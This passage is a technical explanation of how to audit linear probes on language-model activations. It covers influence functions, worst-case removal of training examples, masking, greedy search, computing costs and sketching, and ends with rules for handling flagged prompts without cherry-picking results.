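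### What only a reader can decide

A large deleted residual can have at least four causes. The label may be wrong, or the prompt may be ambiguous, like the statement about Bikini Bottom, which is true only in the cartoon. The language model may represent this prompt differently from the others, perhaps because it has not learned the fact. Or the concept may not be linear in the activations. If truth had one direction for plain statements and another for negated ones, a probe fitted mostly to plain statements could misclassify many correctly labelled negations.

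When most labels are correct, a misclassified item is usually not mislabelled. The classifier in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* was wrong on 39.9 percent of the 37 test items on which the two labellers disagreed and on 12.2 percent of the rest, so disagreement is a warning sign. But the labellers agreed on so many more items that 89 percent of the classifier's mistakes were on those. That classifier was not an activation probe, and two labellers can make the same error, so the exact figure may not carry over.

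A correctly labelled prompt can also score badly because its wording is odd. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested truth probes on superficially altered statements. The AUROC of linear probes fell by 0.43 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the statements' perplexity. Dies and colleagues relabelled invented or fictional statements as true, refitted their probes, and recorded which genuinely true statements the probes no longer classified as true. They also ran a version with prompts instead of probes. In an exploratory analysis, the affected statements tended to be ambiguous, technical or about obscure subjects.

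Checking the label with a second language model does not settle these cases either. For example, the three models classified the CoLA sentence "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" as ungrammatical. Its word order is unusual, but most linguists would accept it, so the original label was probably right.

A person therefore has to read the flagged prompts, preferably before seeing their labels. If a label is clearly wrong, correcting it is better than deleting the example, although the difference is small for a typical activation. In the second table, deleting the mislabelled typical example moves its score from $-2.54$ to $-3.00$, and correcting its label moves the score to $-3.02$. If the label of the atypical and contradictory example is wrong, deleting the example moves its score from $2.79$ to $-3.00$, and correcting the label moves the score to $-4.32$. If a prompt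 is ambiguous, the experimenter can reasonably drop it, provided the rule for dropping prompts doesn't depend on the probe. If the prompt is clear and its label is right, it should stay, since removing it would only hide a case that the probe gets wrong.

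## How few examples must be removed to change the conclusion?

Worst-case removal is a search for the smallest set of training examples whose deletion would reverse a conclusion drawn from a probe. The conclusion might be that the probe beats a baseline, that its direction has a cosine above 0.3 with another direction, or that it gives a certain held-out prompt a positive score. The examples in the set need not share a template or any other feature.

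Trying every set is infeasible because a dataset of 1,200 statements has about $10^{28}$ sets of twelve, and each would need its own refit. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) proposed a shortcut that takes only two fits. They developed it to check whether published results in economics depend on a small share of the data.

### Sort, add up, refit

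Let $\phi(w)$ be a quantity that is positive while the conclusion holds and negative once it fails. If deleting example $i$ changes the weights by about $\Delta_i$, it changes $\phi$ by about $\nabla\phi(w)\cdot\Delta_i$. Broderick and colleagues take $\Delta_i$ from the influence function and estimate the effect of deleting a set as the sum of its members' effects. Under that approximation, the $k$ examples whose deletion lowers $\phi$ the most are the $k$ with the most negative effects. One therefore sorts the examples from the most negative effect upward, adds up their effects until the total would push $\phi$ below zero, deletes those examples and refits.

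The gradient of a held-out activation $z$'s score with respect to the probe weights is $z$ itself. Accuracy and AUROC need a smooth substitute because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves both unchanged, so their gradients are zero. For AUROC, one can apply a logistic function to the score difference of each positive–negative pair and average the results. The refit can then use the real AUROC. If the baseline is also fitted to the training examples, the estimate has to include how removing examples changes the baseline.

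### The cosine as the target

Suppose the conclusion is that the probe's cosine with a fixed unit vector $u$ exceeds some threshold $t$. The cosine and its gradient are

$$c(w)=\frac{u\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad \nabla c(w)=\frac{1}{\lVert w\rVert}\Big(u-c\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\Big).$$

The gradient is at right angles to $w$, so an example that affects only the probe's length gets an effect of zero. The steps for a probe are:

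1. Fit the probe to convergence and compute the one-step change $\Delta_i$ for every example, leaving out the intercept.
2. Multiply each $\Delta_i$ by the gradient to estimate how much deleting that example would change the cosine.
3. Sort the examples from the largest estimated fall to the smallest, and add up the falls until they exceed $c-t$.
4. Delete those examples, repeat any preprocessing, refit the probe and compute the cosine again.

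For the covariance-weighted cosine, one first multiplies $w$, $u$ and every $\Delta_i$ by $\Sigma^{1/2}$.

In high dimensions, step 3 can greatly overstate how many examples must be removed. Suppose we have the earlier 64 mutually orthogonal activations of norm 1, with $\lambda=1$ and no intercept. Let $u$ be the direction of a second probe, fitted to the same activations but with labels for another concept. The two sets of labels agree on 48 examples and disagree on 16, so the cosine between the probes is $(48-16)/64=0.5$.

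To bring the cosine below 0.3, we would delete from the first probe's data examples on which the labels agree. Using the gradient, we estimate that each deletion lowers the cosine by 0.0078, so we would need to delete 26 examples, but 16 are enough. The estimated weights are exact in this case, so the error comes from the gradient approximation. Most of each $\Delta_i$ is perpendicular to both $w$ and $u$, and that part also turns the probe away from $u$. The gradient omits this effect because it depends on the square of that part's length. We can instead add the vectors $\Delta_i$ to $w$ one at a time and compute the cosine after each addition, which gives the correct answer of 16.

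The gradient cannot rank examples when the question is how few deletions would turn the probe 30 degrees from its present direction. The cosine between the probe and its present direction starts at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero, so every example gets a score of zero. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) note the same problem in *Most Influential Subset Selection* for two other targets, the squared change in the weights and the training loss.

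One way around this, which follows from the formulas but still needs testing, is to choose a direction $v$ perpendicular to $w$ and take the $k$ examples whose $\Delta_i$ have the largest components along $v$. The sum of the perpendicular parts of those $\Delta_i$ gives the direction of the next $v$, and the selection repeats. The length of this sum never decreases between rounds, but the search can get stuck at a set that is not the best, so it makes sense to start from several directions.

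### What the search found in economics

Broderick and colleagues reanalysed a lottery for Medicaid health insurance in Oregon, a Mexican cash-transfer programme, and seven microcredit trials. The table gives some of their linear-regression results. In each case, refitting without the chosen observations produced the change listed.

| Study and outcome | Change in the conclusion | Observations removed | Share |
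|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit in Mexico, profit | opposite sign | 1 | 0.01% |
| Microcredit in Mexico, profit | significant, opposite sign | 15 | 0.09% |
| Microcredit in Mongolia, profit | opposite sign | 16 | 1.66% |
| Medicaid, days without impairment | no longer significant | 11 | 0.05% |
| Medicaid, no depression | opposite sign | 123 | 0.53% |
| Cash transfers, non-poor neighbours | opposite sign | 30 | 0.70% |
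| Cash transfers, poor recipients | opposite sign | 697 | 6.63% |

The Mexican microcredit trial had about 16,500 households. Its estimated effect on profit was $-4.55$ dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to 0.40, and removing fifteen changed it to 7.03, with a standard error of 2.55. The original estimate was too uncertain to establish the effect's sign, so the first reversal is less surprising than it sounds. The Medicaid effects were statistically much stronger, most with p-values well below 0.01, but removing about half a percent of the sample reversed the sign of most of them.

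The refits usually confirmed the predicted changes, but not always. In a more complex model of the microcredit data, the method predicted that removing 0.5 percent of the observations would lower the logarithm of one standard deviation from $-2.31$ to $-4.07$, but the refit raised it to $-0.15$. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the same sorting rule to comparisons of gene activity and warns that the approximation is best for small sets of removed cells.

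### Why the search can miss a small set

Huang and colleagues distinguish two ways the search can fail when a small set does exist. The estimated effects may add up to too little to change the conclusion, so the search finds no such set. Or the search may suggest a set, but the conclusion still holds after the analyst deletes that set and refits the model.

The earlier example of twenty identical activations shows only the first kind of failure. Suppose the conclusion is that a held-out prompt with the same activation scores above 5. The score is 9.00, and the influence function estimates that deleting all twenty copies would lower it by 0.90, so the search finds no set whose removal would reverse the conclusion. But refitting without the twenty copies gives a score of zero. Refitting without the top-ranked examples is therefore worthwhile even if their estimated effects are too small to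 reverse the conclusion.

The second kind of failure is worse because the search picks the wrong examples, which can happen because the influence function leaves out leverage. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 points around a line with slope $-1$ and added one point at $x=y=1{,}000{,}000$, which pulled the fitted slope to almost $+1$. Using the influence function led to removing an ordinary point instead of the outlier. By the least-squares formulas, the influence function's estimate of how much removing the outlier would change the slope is only about two billionths, because the fitted line leaves almost no residual at the outlier. Some ordinary points have estimates about three times as large. But the outlier's leverage $h$ is within about a billionth of 1, so dividing its estimate by $1-h$ gives the true change of 2.

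One-step estimates fix this problem, and Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that their rescaled estimates are still additive, so the search still requires only a single sort. But even exact effects for single deletions can mislead when examples mask one another. In another simulation by Huang and colleagues, 1,000 points again followed a slope of $-1$, and ten more lay far to the right and higher up. The overall slope was 0.52, and removing the ten changed it to $-0.99$. Searches based on either the influence function or exact single deletions chose a mixture of the ten and ordinary points, and the slope stayed positive after the refit.

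Both additive searches also failed on real data. In a regression of one gene's activity on another's across 65,539 cells, removing 172 cells reversed the sign of the slope, but neither search could reverse it even when allowed to remove 656. In a regression of house prices on swimming pool area, both missed a set of three houses out of 340.

Hu and colleagues separate masking into two phenomena. The first is amplification, in which removing a set of examples together has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, as with the twenty identical copies.

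The second effect is cancellation, in which deleting two examples together does less than deleting one of them alone. Deleting example $i$ from a least-squares fit changes the residual of example $j$ from $e_j$ to $e_j+h_{ij}e_i/(1-h_i)$, where $h_{ij}$ is their entry in the hat matrix. If $e_i=1$, $e_j=0.1$, $h_i=0.2$ and $h_{ij}=-0.1$, the residual of $j$ becomes $-0.025$. This residual has changed sign, so deleting $j$ as well would usually undo part of the effect of deleting $i$.

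### Greedy search and its limits

A greedy search deletes the most influential example, refits the model, recomputes the effect of deleting each remaining example, and repeats. It handles cancellation better than a single sort because it scores each example on the data that remain. In all the simulated and real examples above from Huang and colleagues, greedy search with exact single-deletion effects found a set that reversed the sign. It was slower than a single sort but took only about 76 seconds on 75,000 points with 50 features. Huang and colleagues tested only least squares in low dimensions and say that logistic and high-dimensional models still need study.

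For a logistic probe, one would use one-step estimates of the effects and refit the probe after each deletion. Hu and colleagues come closest to testing this. They ran a greedy search with influence-function scores for logistic regression on a tabular dataset, with the log odds of a test example's correct label as the target. The search found sets with greater influence than those found by a single sort, at every set size they tried. This is encouraging, but the features were not language-model activations, and the target was not a direction.

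Greedy search can still miss the most influential set of examples because it chooses deletions one at a time. Suppose twenty isolated examples each raise a held-out score by 0.1, while twenty copies of another example together raise it by 9. Deleting the first copy lowers the score by only 0.05, so a greedy search limited to twenty deletions removes the isolated examples and lowers the score by 2. If we know which examples share a template, the search can treat each template as a single candidate and compare its joint effect with the effects of individual examples.

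### What a successful or failed search proves

If refitting the probe without 16 particular examples reverses the conclusion, the smallest set whose removal reverses it has at most 16 members, however crude the method that found those 16. A smaller set may be enough, and putting examples back one at a time and checking whether the conclusion stays reversed can reveal one.

A failed search is much weaker evidence, because the search may have missed a small set because of masking. Proving that no such set exists requires a lower bound on the number of deletions. Huang and colleagues mention algorithms that provide such bounds, but these are for linear regression.

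Removing the strongest support for any conclusion will eventually reverse it, so the share removed matters more than the reversal. In the example with 64 activations, the search had to delete a quarter of the data to bring the cosine from 0.50 to below 0.30, and few people would say that such a cosine depends on a handful of prompts. Deleting 16 activations at random, with the usual mix of agreeing and disagreeing labels, would bring it to about 0.43.

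Broderick and colleagues show that the share of examples that must be removed to reverse a conclusion depends mainly on the ratio of signal to noise, so a small share does not necessarily mean that the data contain outliers or errors. The signal is how far the estimate would have to move to reverse the conclusion, and the noise is the estimate's standard error multiplied by $\sqrt n$. If the estimated effects of removing individual examples follow a normal distribution, removing the most influential 1 percent moves the estimate by 0.027 times the noise, whatever the sample size. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so a conclusion can be statistically significant and still depend on 1 percent of the data.

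The next table shows how many deletions, calculated from this result, would reverse a conclusion that is two standard errors from reversal. The calculation assumes independent examples, normally distributed effects and no ridge penalty.

| Training examples | Deletions needed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11 | 17% |
| 1,200 | 30 | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% |

The same share of examples can therefore mean different things in a small dataset of prompts and a large dataset of tokens. Conclusions based on a small margin are also easier to reverse. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' difference-of-means probe was barely more accurate than their classifier that didn't use activations, so a few deletions might well reverse that ranking even if no prompt is unusual. Findings of no significant difference are especially fragile in large samples. Broderick and colleagues show that, with enough data,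 removing any fixed share of the examples can make a non-significant result significant.

When one class is rare, the share of examples removed should be calculated within that class. Deleting five examples from a dataset with five positives and 1,750 negatives removes only 0.3 percent of the data, but it could remove every positive. Using additive scores to choose which examples to keep can also leave out whole classes. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), networks trained on the subsets of images with the best influence scores did worse than networks trained on random subsets for this reason.

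Broderick and colleagues recommend treating a result that depends on a small share of the data as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population, rather than discarding it. For a probe, a different population would mean a somewhat different set of prompts.

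## How would one audit a probe, and what does it cost?

An auditor uses the one-step formulas to rank the training examples and prompts, refits the probe without the top-ranked ones, and then reads those. With a few thousand examples, an ordinary computer can do all the calculations, and exact refits can often replace the formulas.

1. Set aside a test set that shares no prompts or templates with the training data. Choose the preprocessing recipe and the penalty without using it, and keep both choices for every later fit.
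2. Fit the probe until its gradient is close to zero.
3. Compute each example's leverage, its deleted score, and the angle by which deleting it would turn the probe.
4. Estimate the turn for whole prompts and whole templates with the joint Newton step.
5. Refit the probe without each top-ranked example or group, then without all of them, re-estimating any scaling from the remaining data.
6. Refit it without equally many random examples that have the same balance of labels.
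7. Read the flagged prompts, mixed with some unflagged ones, before looking at labels or scores.
8. Report the direction and the test results with and without the examples that the reading led you to change.

### Finishing the fit

All the formulas assume the gradient is zero at the fitted weights $w$. If the solver stopped early and left a gradient $g$, the refit differs from $w$ by roughly the one-step estimate minus $H_{(-i)}^{-1}g$. The extra term is roughly the change the solver had left to make, so it has little to do with example $i$. An auditor can check for this by comparing the length of $H^{-1}g$ with the median one-step change. If that length isn't far smaller, a few more Newton steps should finish the fit.

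Scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* defaults to a tolerance of 0.0001 and at most 100 iterations, which may be too loose for measuring the effect of deleting an example. Suppose a solver minimizes the average loss over 2,000 examples and stops once no component of the gradient exceeds 0.0001. Deleting an example with a residual of 0.1 and a largest coordinate of 1.5 leaves a gradient whose largest component is 0.000075. A refit that starts from the old weights would stop immediately, and the example would seem to have no influence. A much stricter tolerance, like the one in Rubinstein and Hopkins' refits, avoids this.

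Refitting the probe on the full data from a different starting point also helps, because it shows how far the weights move when nothing is deleted. In *Influence Sketching*, Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues (2016) ranked 2.3 million software files by an approximate Cook's distance for a malware classifier. Deleting 23 random files changed the weights of their penalized logistic regression by a total of 4,486, and deleting 23,000 changed them by 4,979. A thousand times as many deletions added only 11 percent, so most of the movement probably had another cause, such as fits that had not converged. Deleting the 23 top-ranked files moved the weights by 4,646, hardly more than deleting 23 random ones. The top-ranked files' influence became clear only with larger deletions, as removing the top 23,000 moved the weights by 30,504.

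If the probe came from a deliberately short training run, training it to convergence would produce a different probe. An auditor should instead repeat the short run once for each example, leaving that example out and keeping the same starting weights and number of passes. For Reblitz-Richardson's 64 sentences, that means 64 short runs per probe.

### What the software computes

The formulas in SAS are for unpenalized maximum likelihood, and the statsmodels example of influence measures also uses an unpenalized fit. Yadlowsky and colleagues released a Python package, built on scikit-learn, that estimates leave-one-out scores, but it too assumes no penalty. scikit-learn can fit a ridge-penalized probe, but the documentation for its logistic-regression class lists no method for computing leverage or influence. The code that Rubinstein and Hopkins released for their experiments comes closest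 to what an auditor needs. Many auditors will probably write the few lines of linear algebra themselves.

The vasoconstriction data are a good test of such code. With a penalty near zero, the code should reproduce the leverages and Cook's distances in the earlier table. The Cook's distances from statsmodels are a third as large because statsmodels divides them by the number of coefficients, which is three here.

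Since scikit-learn's $C$ is $1/\lambda$, keeping it fixed also keeps the penalty fixed after a deletion. Two other settings need more care.

The leverage formula has to treat the intercept as the solver does. The liblinear solver appends a constant, called `intercept_scaling`, to every activation and penalizes its weight like any other, so the formula has to append the same constant and keep $\lambda$ on that entry. The other solvers leave the intercept unpenalized, which adds exactly 1 to the sum of the leverages. If the intercept is unpenalized, a probe with a single positive example has no finite refit once that example is removed, because the intercept would fall without limit.

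The other is the "balanced" class weighting, which scikit-learn recomputes from the labels at every fit. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive has a weight of 175.5. Removing one positive raises the weight of each of the other four to 219.25, so the positives together still count as much as the negatives. The one-step formula assumes that the remaining weights stay the same. Passing the original weights to each refit makes the refits agree with the formula. An audit that is meant to include the reweighting needs refits with balanced weights.

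### Why fixed cutoffs fail

The usual rule of flagging leverages above twice the mean fails when $d$ exceeds $n$, because nearly every activation then has a component outside the span of the others. With $k=4{,}096$ weights and $n=2{,}000$ examples, the cutoff of $2k/n$ is 4.1, but leverage cannot exceed 1.

Replacing $k$ with the effective degrees of freedom corrects the arithmetic but makes the result depend on the penalty. In the earlier example with one activation of norm 10 and 63 of norm 1, all at right angles to each other, the corrected rule flags the long activation at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=0.0001$ it flags nothing, because even the short activations have leverages of 0.88.

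A threshold of twice the mean Cook's distance can flag many ordinary examples. If the distances were distributed like the square of a standard normal variable, about 16 percent would exceed it, or roughly 315 of 2,000 ordinary examples. It makes more sense to decide how many refits and readings are feasible and take that many examples from the top of each ranking.

The random removals in step 6 show how unusual the top-ranked examples are, but the comparison depends on how we ranked them. Suppose we rank examples by their effect on one number, such as the probe's cosine with another probe, and the effects are normally distributed. By Broderick and colleagues' formula, removing the top 20 of 2,000 examples would move that number about 12 times as far as removing 20 random ones typically would, even though no example is an outlier. A large ratio is therefore not evidence of bad data.

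Ranking by the size of the turn avoids most of this problem when the individual changes are nearly perpendicular. Their squared lengths then approximately add, so the top-ranked set turns the probe further only to the extent that its members do individually. Either way, the turn in degrees is more informative than the ratio.

### Two thousand examples

With $n=2{,}000$ and $d=4{,}096$, working with the $n\times n$ matrix of inner products takes less computation than working with the $d\times d$ Hessian. The table counts multiply-adds without using the matrix's symmetry. Using it would roughly halve the counts in the first two rows. The times assume $10^{11}$ multiply-adds per second, a plausible rate for a desktop processor on large matrices.

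| Calculation | Multiply-adds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the $n\times n$ matrix, $n^2d$ | $1.6\times10^{10}$ | 0.2 seconds |
| Factoring it, $n^3/3$ | $2.7\times10^{9}$ | 0.03 seconds |
| Completing the inverse, for all the leverages | $5.3\times10^{9}$ | 0.05 seconds |
| All the one-step changes in $w$, $n^2d$ | $1.6\times10^{10}$ | 0.2 seconds |
| 2,000 full refits of ten Newton steps each | $5.3\times10^{13}$ | 9 minutes |

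The refits are this fast because they share the matrix of inner products. Each Newton step rescales the matrix's rows and columns with the new curvature weights and factors it again. If every refit restandardizes the activations, forming the matrix each time adds about five and a half minutes.

For a single probe of this size, single deletions need no approximation, because one can refit the probe without each example and measure exactly how far its direction rotates. Doing this for all 1,200 of Ying and colleagues' statements would take just over a minute.

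But the computing time grows with the fourth power of $n$. Auditing Balp-Straffon and colleagues' 5,000 activations would take about six hours, or a few minutes on a GPU a hundred times as fast. Starting each refit at its one-step estimate should save several of the ten steps.

Approximations are more useful when there are many probes. Auditing one probe at each of 80 layers would take about 12 hours with exact refits and about half a minute with the one-step formula. One could then run exact refits for only the highest-ranked examples. Approximations also help in choosing which groups of examples to leave out together, since exact refits that leave out one example at a time still miss the influence of a group of near-copies.

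### A million tokens

For a million token activations of the same length, the $n\times n$ matrix would have $10^{12}$ entries, so the $d\times d$ Hessian is the better choice. Forming it takes $nd^2 \approx 1.7\times10^{13}$ multiply-adds, and factoring it takes only $2.3\times10^{10}$ more. Computing every leverage from the inverse takes another $1.7\times10^{13}$. At the same assumed speed, the whole calculation takes about six minutes, so even here there is no need to approximate the leverages.

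Refitting the probe without each token in turn is impractical, because a refit of ten Newton steps takes about 28 minutes and a million refits would take 53 years. Single tokens are rarely the right unit to remove anyway. If the tokens come from 5,000 prompts of 200 tokens each, the joint Newton steps for all the prompts take less than $10^{12}$ multiply-adds beyond the inverse already computed. Refitting without each of the top 20 prompts in turn would then take about nine hours at ten steps per refit, and less from a good starting point.

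The activations take up 16 GB in single precision. The audit can read them in batches because the Hessian is a sum over examples, but scikit-learn may copy them to double precision, which would require another 33 GB.

Single precision can also make the inverse Hessian inaccurate. A thousand copies of a first-token activation of norm 17,536, each with a fitted probability near one half, add curvature of about $8\times10^{10}$ along their direction. With $\lambda=1$, the Hessian's largest and smallest eigenvalues can differ by that factor, but single precision has only about seven significant digits. The Hessian should therefore be accumulated and factored in double precision.

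### When sketching pays

Sketching replaces each activation with a shorter vector made of random combinations of its coordinates. It is useful when the $d \times d$ Hessian and the corresponding $n \times n$ matrix are both too large to factor. For example, a probe on the concatenated activations of 80 layers with 8,192 numbers each has 655,360 weights, and its Hessian would take up 1.7 TB in single precision.

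Wojnowicz and colleagues reduced 98,450 features to 5,000 and computed scores for all 2.3 million files in about an hour and a half on one cloud machine. Two runs with independent random projections gave scores with a correlation of 0.9995, which is good evidence that the ranking did not depend on the random draw. The leverages were probably too small, though, because leverages in an unpenalized fit sum to the number of dimensions, so projection lowers their average from as much as 0.042 to 0.002. Wojnowicz and colleagues also treated their penalized fit as if it had no penalty, and warned that this could in theory produce "grave distortions".

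*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how many dimensions a sketch needs. Without a penalty, exact results for every pair of gradients require at least as many dimensions as the curvature matrix's rank, which is often close to $n$. With a ridge penalty, the number required is proportional to the effective degrees of freedom, because directions with curvature far below $\lambda$ hardly affect the inverse. In the paper's tests, 10 to 100 times the effective degrees of freedom was enough.

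For Ying and colleagues' statements, the estimate of roughly a hundred effective degrees of freedom would imply a sketch of 1,000 to 10,000 dimensions. The activations have only 8,192 dimensions, so sketching would save little or nothing. A larger penalty $\lambda$ would allow a smaller sketch, but the audit has to use the probe's actual penalty.

A sketch can also create spurious influence on held-out prompts. When $d$ exceeds $n$, a held-out activation has a component orthogonal to all the training activations. In the exact formula for a probe without an intercept, this component contributes nothing to an example's effect on the held-out score. Random projection mixes it with the other directions, so it does contribute, which Hu and colleagues call leakage. Leakage shrinks as the sketch gets longer, but their bound on it grows as $\lambda$ falls.

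*RandALO* (2024) estimates approximate leave-one-out results from Jacobian-vector products of the fitted model. In its experiments, this estimated out-of-sample error more accurately than K-fold cross-validation and took less computation. However, out-of-sample error is averaged over examples, so errors in individual estimates can cancel, and the method may be less reliable for ranking examples.

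Subsampling is simpler for token data. Keeping a tenth of the tokens in every prompt preserves the number of prompts, and dividing $\lambda$ by ten keeps the penalty in proportion to the summed loss. Each remaining token has higher leverage than it had in the full dataset, so the results describe the probe fitted to the subsample. If a prompt looks decisive, confirming it requires refitting the probe on the full data.

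### What to do with the flagged examples

Deleting the examples an audit flags can make a probe worse. When Wojnowicz and colleagues deleted the tenth of their training files ranked most influential, accuracy on an unaltered test set fell from 99.47 to 90.24 percent. Deleting a random tenth lowered it only to 99.45 percent. The influential files evidently included many that improved the classifier.

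Reading the files was more useful. They examined the ten most influential misclassified files, all labelled clean. Eight were malicious or suspicious, including a video editor infected with a worm. The other two, an installer for encryption software and a printer driver, were legitimate and correctly labelled. The classifier may have lacked features to tell such programs from malware.

An experimenter can also get almost any result they want by repeatedly deleting examples. In the previous section's example, two probes agreed on 48 of 64 labels and had a cosine of 0.50. Deleting the 16 disagreements from the first probe's data raises the cosine to 0.87, but this isn't evidence that the two concepts are related. Similarly, deleting every example the probe misclassifies will raise its accuracy on the remaining examples even if the probe hasn't improved.

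A test set gives an unbiased estimate of a probe's accuracy only if nobody uses it to choose which training examples to delete. Suppose that 20 cleaned versions of a dataset all give probes with a true accuracy of 80 percent, and we compare them on 200 test prompts. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 85 percent by luck. Versions of one dataset share most of their examples, so the apparent gain would be smaller, but it would still be due to luck. The experimenter should therefore settle the cleaned training set first, then test the original probe and the cleaned one once each.

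Auditors should also write down the rules for correcting or dropping a prompt before anyone sees the ranking. If they check only prompts where the probe disagrees with the label, every correction moves the labels towards the probe's predictions. Reading an equal number of random prompts under the same rules shows how common errors are elsewhere.

The test labels may contain the same errors as the training labels. If they do, correcting only the training set can lower the measured accuracy while raising the true accuracy, as Wojnowicz and colleagues point out. Before the final comparison, someone who has seen neither the probe's scores nor the audit should check the test labels by the same rules. The write-up can then report the angle between the two probes, both test scores, and the number of prompts read, corrected and dropped, with the reason for each change.
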